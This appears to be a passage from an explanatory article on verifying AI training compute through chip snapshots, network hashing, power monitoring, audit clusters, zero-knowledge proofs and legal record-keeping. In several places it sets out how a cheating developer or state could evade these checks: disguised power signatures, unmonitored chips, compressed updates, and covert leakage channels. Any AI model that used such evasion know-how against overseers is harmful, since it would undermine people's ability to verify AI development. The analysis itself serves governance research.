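To find the run with probability p, the verifier therefore needs

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × Tₘ / T, where q = [H / (aTC)] × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)).

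One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by a developer with 100,000 H100s that take one snapshot every ten days on average. An H100 performs at most 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day in the 16-bit format, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips (0.314% of the total) for a year. In a 30-day round, 95% of those chips take at least one snapshot, so q is 0.298%. A 90% chance of detection requires ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.00298) = 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 per round, which matches the entry in Shavit's table. The caption gives the run length as 30 days, but a 30-day run would need 758 inspections, so the entries must assume a year.

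The length of the run hardly affects how easy it is to find, because a slower run uses fewer chips but gives the verifier more rounds in which to find them. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips run at their peak speed. At half that speed, the same run would need twice as many chip-days and would be about twice as easy to find.

A snapshot from early in a run is weak evidence of a violation, because the developer can truthfully present it as a short run that it stopped. H therefore has to count only the work done after the run passes the legal limit, and Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch a run that exceeds a limit of 10^25 FLOP by 50%, the verifier has to set H to 5 × 10^24, which raises inspections in the example to about 1,530 a year.

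### The same calculation with the chips of 2026

Shavit chose 100,000 chips in 2023, and the largest developers now use at least ten times as many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to January 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach roughly 37 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

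The table keeps Shavit's other assumptions: a year-long run, 30-day rounds, a snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection.

| Chips that the inspectors sample | H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for 10^25 FLOP | Inspections a year for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's example | 100,000 | 763 | 75 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 13,300 | 1,330 |
| World, January 2026 | 15 million | 115,000 | 11,500 |
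| World, end of 2026 (rough estimate) | 37 million | 283,000 | 28,300 |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspectors always have to visit about 0.76% of the chips each year. The calculation counts chips in H100-equivalents because the result depends on the fleet's total computing power. If the fleet had fewer, faster chips, the run would also use fewer, and its share of the fleet would stay the same.

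The rows for the whole world matter because several companies, perhaps under pressure from their government, could share one run. Shavit proposes inspecting every owner's chips as a single fleet. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips per year, which Shavit considers feasible, the estimate for the end of 2026 works out to about 283 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Shavit reached a similar number of inspectors for a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and expected the world to take several more years to get there. It has probably passed that amount of computing power already.

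At the present growth rate, the number of inspections needed to catch a run of a fixed size rises 2.5-fold every year. By the end of 2027, enforcing a 10^25 FLOP limit would take about 700,000 inspections. An inspectorate could more easily keep up with runs near the frontier if those runs keep growing, but Anthropic's statement suggests that some frontier models don't need much more compute than before. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a run that used only 8-bit numbers would need about half the chip time and take about twice as many inspections to catch.

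Most of the inspections would take place at cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could reach most chips by dealing with five companies. But a chip that one developer rented in March may be rented by another in June. The developer renting the chip when a snapshot is taken has to explain that snapshot, so inspectors would also need the cloud company's allocation records to identify the developer.

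### What the chips would need

Chip snapshots require each chip to have a permanent serial number, a private key for signing its logs, and a mechanism that refuses firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed. The chip must also refuse older firmware versions that don't keep logs. If a chip lacks these features, Shavit suggests permanently attaching a processor that has them.

The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. And AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that produces no weights. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish such jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

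Many of today's chips already have versions of the security features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have introduced or announced them, but says attackers could probably break the current versions. This is why Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips physically instead of relying on reports the chips send. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but would struggle to hide the damage.

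A chip could also count its own operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them, so they would be weak evidence if a developer wanted to mislead. In one design, secure counters would take up less than 1% of the chip's area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. If work started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034.

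By then, chips without the new features would be a small part of the total. After four years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the chips in use today would make up less than 3% of world capacity. That would still be about 37 million H100-equivalents, minus whatever had broken or been scrapped. One percent of them, running at half speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but this would deter a government that wants to hide a run less than it would deter a company.

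### Hashing what enters and leaves a data centre

A verifier can also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that sits on every external connection. The device hashes all the data that passes in either direction and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data inside a secure facility, where the verifier can check that a declared job produced it. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, by the same calculation as for false training segments.

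The developer will want proof that the device doesn't leak information, and the verifier will want proof that its record is complete. Building one processor that both sides trust is difficult, because either might suspect that the other planted a flaw during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues instead use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, so that the developer can see exactly what the verifier receives and confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers from a joint procedure that neither side can control alone.

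The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed. If a developer secretly trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and moved it elsewhere, 0.81 TB of weights would have to pass through the device. A 100-gigabit connection carries up to 1,080 TB a day, so the weights would be 0.075% of a day's traffic at full capacity. If the verifier samples in proportion to the amount of data, it would need about 4,000 checks for a 95% chance of sampling some of the weights. The developer would then have to explain what the data was.

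The device can't detect hidden work whose results stay inside the building, such as training a second model that the developer uses only for research in the same data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect further taps on the network between the chips to close part of this gap by capturing the numbers that the chips exchange during training, and they plan to describe these taps in a later paper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps inside the cluster one of its stronger options because inspectors could add them to existing hardware. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to show from the captured traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work.

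So far the device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors would still have to watch the building to make sure no other connection exists. The developer would also have to keep a lot of data, because chatbot services often send each token separately with about 200 bytes of packaging. A trillion tokens sent this way take up about 200 TB, 50 times as much as the tokens alone.

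Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler measure for data centres that a developer declares are only for serving users. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange gradients at high speed, while chips that generate text need to send out very little data. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The data centre could still serve text efficiently but would be very inefficient at large training runs. This measure requires physical access and monitoring but no access to the developer's code. It doesn't help with data centres where a developer openly trains its models, which are also the most convenient places for an undeclared run.

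### Measuring electricity

Power use during training rises and falls about once a second, because the chips work at full power while they calculate a step and use less while they exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this pattern in the power supply of a whole data centre. To detect it, a meter outside the developer's control would have to take at least two readings a second.

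The rhythm isn't steady, because one slow chip or a congested connection delays the whole step. A test for a fixed frequency fails once the rhythm drifts. Kimpson and colleagues use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it wanders. When the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

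A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at every data centre, so a verifier would have to combine many windows before acting. Kimpson and colleagues did this for runs that an operator tries to disguise. Only one of eight disguises defeated the method, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

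Kimpson and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated power data. In the simulation, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and a hidden run that used a small part of a large site would leave a much fainter signal. Other work with a similar cycle can also cause false alarms. The method can detect training, but not how much compute it uses or which model it produces. It would be useful at a data centre that is supposed to only serve users, but of little use where the developer trains models all year.

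Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests whether a single chip is still doing its declared work. The verifier records the chip's electrical current while it does that work, then raises an alarm whenever the current later looks different. This method needs no examples of forbidden work. Earlier systems learned from labelled examples of training and identified it with 97 to 98% accuracy, but the accuracy of some fell as low as 43% when an operator disguised training in ways their examples didn't cover.

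The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared activities, some only five seconds long. The typical delay was three seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

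One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 68,000 a day in a cluster of 25,000 chips, which would be unmanageable. A verifier would have to set a stricter limit or look for alarms on many chips at once. The second option is reasonable because large training runs use many chips. The experiment used a small model with 168 million parameters, so it's uncertain how well the results carry over to chips that work together on a frontier model.

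The check also depends on the recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out one kind of declared work, the alarm usually goes off constantly, and the verifier will notice. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. If training contaminates the recording, the alarm can stay silent during both declared work and hidden training. Kimpson suggests running a known piece of training as a test, which exposes some faulty recordings but not all. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely, and it should use separate recordings to learn what the declared work looks like and to set the alarm limit.

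An electricity meter can also put an upper limit on total compute. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so 10^25 FLOP at half of peak speed takes about 8 gigawatt-hours. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would use about 16,600 gigawatt-hours in a year at full power. A 1% error in accounting for that total could hide about 20 runs of 10^25 FLOP, or two of 10^26. The *Verifying International Agreements on AI* report would narrow this margin by re-running samples of the declared work and calculating how much power the rest should have used. It lists that calculation as an open research problem.

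### Chips outside any declared cluster

Shavit's supply-chain monitoring would use a directory of every AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory, to find undeclared chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors could count each plant's output and follow the chips through packaging to the first buyer. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and losses. The random inspections would also test the directory, because an inspector who asks for a chip by serial number learns whether the owner still has it.

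Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because many smaller sites may soon be able to train a model together. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, which requires no new technology. They would still have to account for chips that changed hands before any directory existed. Epoch AI's ownership figures, for example, don't include chips smuggled to China.

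For hidden clusters, the remaining evidence comes mostly from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies among its six layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, since they need no new hardware and governments have used them elsewhere. Their value depends on how many employees know about a hidden run and how loyal they are. A large run needs people to build the cluster, maintain it and prepare the data, and any of them might report it. But nobody can calculate the probability that one of them will, whereas a verifier can calculate the probability that a random sample of chips will reveal a violation.

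## How an audit would run, and who would have to keep what

Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants a regulator to believe the figure but won't hand over its weights, text or code. Shavit describes an audit in which the verifier handles only hashes and never sees the files. For this run it would go as follows:

1. The developer starts from an agreed kind of random seed. During training it saves the settings, the code, the batches in order and the checkpoints, and records every source of randomness so that similar machines can repeat the run.
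2. At regular intervals it sends the verifier hashes of these files, along with the snapshot hashes that its chips logged. It may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, so that the verifier can spot suspicious segments.
3. The verifier chooses which chips to inspect, which segments to re-run and which pieces of training text to examine.
4. The verifier gives the chosen hashes to an isolated cluster, and the developer loads the matching files. The cluster hashes each file itself and rejects any that differ.
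5. The cluster trains from the first checkpoint of each segment and compares the result with the recorded one. If a chip logged a snapshot at that point, the cluster also compares that part of the weights.
6. The cluster reports only that the developer passed or failed. A failure leads to an investigation.

Once the record passes the audit, the verifier can run further programs on it. To check a compute claim, one program would count the parameters, tokens and steps and output only whether the total compute is within 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

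The cluster must have no connection to the outside and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, but expects it will be hard to keep them compatible with what developers use. With 299 draws from 30,000 segments, the audit would take 11 days on 1,000 H100s, as worked out earlier. The developer would have to load about 1.45 PB of starting checkpoints, which takes a day and a half over a 100-gigabit connection. If the training repeats exactly, the recorded end states can stay outside, because the cluster only needs their hashes.

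Shavit also sketches a cheaper check, in which the verifier asks for extra checkpoints between two recorded ones and the developer recomputes them in its own data centre. A developer with a genuine record can do this, but a forger may be unable to produce consistent checkpoints. The shared cluster would still check some of the results, but it wouldn't have to be equipped for large-scale training.

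Even a pass-or-fail verdict can leak information if the verifier writes the program that produces it, because a dishonest verifier could make the program fail a segment on purpose to signal something about the data. If the cluster gave a separate verdict for each of 299 segments, those verdicts could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The developer would therefore want a single verdict for the whole audit, or the right to read the program first. Letting the developer read it would conflict with Shavit's idea that verifiers should keep some of their tests secret.

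Developers would have to keep records of far more than their largest runs. A logged piece of weights from a small experiment looks the same as one from a frontier run, so a developer needs a record of every run on any chip that the inspectors pick. Since it doesn't know in advance which chips those will be, it has to keep records for every chip they might pick. Shavit leaves open how a developer could efficiently show that a chip took part only in a short run. For a short run from a random start, the seed, settings and training text might be enough, since the verifier could repeat the whole run without any checkpoints.

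### Who has to trust the cluster

Shavit's audit depends on machines that both sides trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, advises researchers against trying to build such machines for rival states. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies risks from superintelligent AI. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

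Cankaya proposes three small clusters inside a sealed area in the developer's own building. The developer trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. The clusters come from different suppliers, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Optical splitters send the same files to each cluster, and nothing leaves unless all three produce the same result. The verifier needs to trust only its own cluster to be sure no false "pass" gets out. The developer sees every output and can compare it with its own cluster's, which makes it hard for the verifier's machines to leak anything.

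Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation, controlled by a small, simple device that the cluster's owner trusts. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the recorded result, so a tampered chip can't just return the expected answer.

Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough. That is plausible for checking text generation, but re-running training takes more hardware. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks does the work of about 180 H100s, so it would need two months to repeat 1% of the Llama-sized run, and each of the three clusters would have to repeat that 1%.

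Letting one side supply the machine would be simpler. If only the verifier trusts it, the verdict is reliable, but the developer has to load its secrets into a rival's computer. Sealing the room limits how much can leak. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits per second, though not to stop them entirely. At one kilobit per second, copying the model's 405 billion weights would take about 200 years, but sending a 3,000-character description of a new training method would take only 24 seconds.

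If only the developer trusts the machine, the developer's secrets are safe, but the verifier can't tell which program produced the verdict. For text generation, the verifier can get around this by limiting how much data enters the machine. Once the machine holds the fixed model, a million tokens of input take about 2 MB, while the full state for one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 TB. A strict limit on input size therefore allows generation but not training, whatever program runs. The limit doesn't help check a training record, because the declared job is then training.

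Cankaya also counts a missing file, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure. A re-run that gives a different result, or a disagreement between the clusters, may mean either a false record or a technical fault. Both sides have to agree beforehand how to investigate such cases and how much more the developer must reveal at each stage. Without such a procedure, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a fault, or a verifier could soon wreck the agreement by treating every bug as a violation. The two sides also need a limit on faults, because whoever controls a machine can leak one bit by making it fail on purpose.

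### Proofs instead of a shared machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. The developer would do the checking on its own computers and send the verifier a short file, so nobody would need an isolated cluster.

The obstacle has been the extra computation required. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used in training, and noted that the developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both problems come from how existing proof systems work. These systems convert the model's numbers into a form suited to cryptography, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the chips performed. They also prove the calculation as a whole, and the fastest system takes about 15 minutes to do this for one forward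 pass of a model with 13 billion parameters.

In their design, the chips calculate as usual and hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and passes the results privately to a proof program, which checks only a random part of them. For example, the product of two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices has 268 million entries, of which the auditor picks 4,605. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. Checking the sample takes 58,000 times less work than checking the whole product.

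The proof system also has the chips' rounding rules built in, so proving each multiplication takes about 11 times less work than it would by imitating the chip in software. Together, the two savings reduce the work by a factor of about 650,000.

Before training, the developer publishes a maximum number of FLOP. Each proved step adds its operations to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the maximum. The developer keeps the architecture private, although an outsider could still infer the number of layers and the rough size of the model. The total covers only the declared run, so it would not include a second run elsewhere.

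Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training would cost 2 to 10% more, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the increase comes from making the run repeatable, and hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5%. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier factor of 500,000, because it leaves out the work of producing proofs. The researchers expect the proofs to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, since the auditor samples only a few steps.

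Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The prototype would cover only the pretraining of dense models in a single data centre. It would leave out traffic between chips in the same server, as well as mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which they admit matter more and more at the frontier. They also say that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a network with even a million parameters, and that they would have to redesign the system if this failed. They list thirteen open problems, so 36 months looks optimistic.

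Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until they mature, but they may become practical sooner for text generation. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one older A100 chip to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one chip could prove 299 sampled passes in less than three days.

| Method | Danger to the developer's secrets | Danger of a false "pass" | Main cost |
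|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster that both sides trust | Low | Low | Showing that complex chips have no hidden flaws |
| A cluster that only the verifier trusts | High for anything short, such as a training method | Low | Sealing and guarding the room |
| A cluster that only the developer trusts | Very low | High for training, lower for text generation | Little extra hardware |
| Three clusters with matching results | Low | Low | Three re-runs of every segment, and guards |
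| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very low | Very low if the design works | 2 to 10% on training, and years of development |

For a domestic regulator, the first or second option is probably good enough, because tax and bank inspectors already see confidential records under a legal duty of secrecy. The more elaborate arrangements are meant for audits between states that expect each other to steal confidential material.

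### How long to keep what

Shavit would have the developer store its files until the verifier has inspected them. This keeps costs down, but it makes the verifier's sample the last chance to test most of the run. After the developer deletes a checkpoint, its hash can only confirm that a copy found later is genuine. Cankaya prefers records that the verifier can reopen at any time, because a cheating developer would then have to fool future software as well as today's.

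If the training run can be repeated exactly, the developer can keep the training text, the code and a few hundred checkpoints, delete the other checkpoints after the draw, and regenerate them if a question comes up years later.

Final weights should be kept longer, because in Europe the compute used to train them also counts towards any later model that starts from them. A developer that deletes the earlier model's record can no longer support the new model's total, so it has to keep that record for as long as any model descended from the earlier one is on the market. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though for reasons unrelated to audits.

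The periods below follow from these arguments. No law or agreement sets them.

| What to keep | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all files, and the random numbers behind each draw | Both sides | Indefinitely, since they take up a few megabytes |
| Checkpoints that the draw didn't select | Developer | Until the draw, except for a few hundred |
| Files for the selected segments | Developer | Until the verdict is final and any dispute is over |
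| Training text, code, settings and software versions | Developer | While the model or a descendant is on the market, subject to privacy law |
| Final weights | Developer | The same, and preferably longer |
| Logs of failures, discarded steps and rejected synthetic data | Developer | The same |
| The verifier's test programs and verdicts | Verifier | The same |

The verifier in this scheme keeps only hashes and verdicts, so a break-in at the regulator's office would not expose any weights or text.

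### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, training compute and training time, and the type and origin of the data. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

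The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form with fields for the compute figure and the method used to calculate it. Signatories promise to keep each version of the completed form until ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers fill in the form themselves, so an old copy shows only what the developer claimed at the time.

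If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model and ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. This could show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, and the Act doesn't require the provider to keep the checkpoints that would reveal the token count. For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, authorities can demand access to the training data, but the Act's ten-year retention rule for those systems again covers documentation, not data.

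American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If they black out part of a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training datasets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 as amended. None of the three laws requires anyone to keep checkpoints or training text for a later check.

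The US federal government has no equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both the order and the European threshold relied on developers' own reports. The simplest legal change would be to extend the European code's promise to keep forms for ten years so that it also covers hashes and final weights, which would cost a developer almost nothing.

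### How much a developer would have to reveal

The most demanding recent proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower limit in about a week. The developer would have to report each supervised run before it starts and submit all the code and data and a FLOP estimate. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing.

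An international technical body could ask for any checkpoint, including the final one. Inspectors could read the data on site under supervision, but couldn't carry storage devices or data out of the building. The draft would also require a developer to count its operations both as they were performed and converted to 16-bit equivalents, and to report whichever total is higher, which settles a question that Anthropic's December statement left open.

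The article on training sets no period for keeping the files. Inspectors who follow a run from its first day need them less, but without them, inspectors could not investigate a suspicion that arose a year later. Keeping the files would cost little at these sizes, and 1,000 H100s could repeat 1% of a run at the 10^24 limit in about seven hours.

In the system overview, Cankaya gives an example of a rule that exposes much less than the treaty does: developers would commit hashes of all checkpoints and their training data to at least one independent body, without revealing the checkpoints or data themselves. The rules differ because they check different things, not because of ideology, since both documents come from MIRI's technical governance team. Inspectors have to read code to enforce the treaty's limits on what developers may train and which methods they may use, but a check on a compute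 total can work with hashes.

A third proposal would make most of the secrecy unnecessary. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) recommends a policy called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and all AI research becomes public. Rivals could then examine each other's training methods openly, and an isolated cluster would only have to protect things like weights and personal data. Companies that compete on their methods would resist this more than they would resist any audit.

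According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and at least 98.5% of China's chips would sit in data centres that American auditors can monitor. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s, an unmonitored 1.5% running at half speed could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about 15 days. A treaty on that basis could rule out very large secret runs, but not one at that threshold.

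### Whether totals are enough

Lifland proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute, but only by broad category of use. Retained training records would help auditors check the compute that a company lists as training.

Lifland thinks even rules that don't mention compute depend on such disclosures. For example, a company might promise to wait several months before its own staff use a new model. An auditor can confirm this only by knowing what runs on all the company's chips. Lifland also wants rules to slow research and not just large training runs. If companies only delayed the runs, they would accumulate unused improvements and then advance suddenly once a run went ahead. Checkpoints are least useful for checking limits on research, because much of it consists of small experiments that leave few files worth keeping.

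Cankaya expects compute totals to fail against a state that cheats in secret. An auditor can tell little about what a model is for from its training FLOP or from the share of compute spent on training. Cankaya therefore wants devices on the data centre's network connections to collect evidence that identifies every forward pass. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

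The two proposals suit different situations. A government can fine a company, question its employees and demand its invoices, so audited totals would already be a large improvement on unaudited ones. Rival states have none of these powers over each other, so they may need a record of every forward pass. That would be far more than a regulator needs to enforce a legal threshold in FLOP, which applies only to the total.

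### Checking inference before training

Several groups want to begin with inference, the use of a finished model to produce output. Amodo Design is an engineering company that tests network taps and ways to wipe a computer's memory. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, it lists the claim that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training" among those it hopes to make provable.

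Inference is easier to monitor than training. Cankaya notes that a few hundred chips can serve a large model by themselves, so a monitor only has to watch the modest traffic of questions and answers. A training run may fill a whole data centre, so a monitor has to either draw the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the very fast links between chips.

Inspectors could also slow any secret training by capping each rack's connection. At 10 MB per second, which should be enough for text, sending one gradient for a trillion-parameter model in 8-bit numbers takes about 28 hours. A cheat could reduce this delay by having each rack train its own copy of the model and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. The machines that trained the public model Covenant-72B compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. With a trillion parameters and ten seconds per step, each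 rack would compute for five minutes and then transmit for 46 minutes, so training would take about ten times as long. Nobody has shown that this method works as well with thousands of racks as it did with about 20.

Wiping each rack's memory regularly would erase anything stored there since the last wipe. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for random pieces back to confirm that nothing else is stored there. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for their disks.

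Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead start with the first phase of training, because it is the largest single block of training compute and every later version of a model builds on it. Their argument is the better one when the claim is about one model's compute, because an inference check reveals nothing about how a finished model was made.

Inference checks help rule out training that is missing from the training record. If Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is typical, about half of a large developer's compute serves users. Confirming that those chips did no training would roughly halve the chip time in which a developer could hide an undeclared run. But a cluster that only generates text could still contribute to training by producing millions of practice answers for a model being trained on a few unmonitored chips elsewhere. European rules count the compute used to generate those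 answers towards the model's total, so the verifier would also need to know where the answers went.

Developers could start auditing training runs without a treaty or new hardware. Shavit suggests that companies log their large runs, publish hashes of the records and help one another check those records with simple tests. They would learn what an audit costs and where it fails, although the audit wouldn't prove that they had done no other training.
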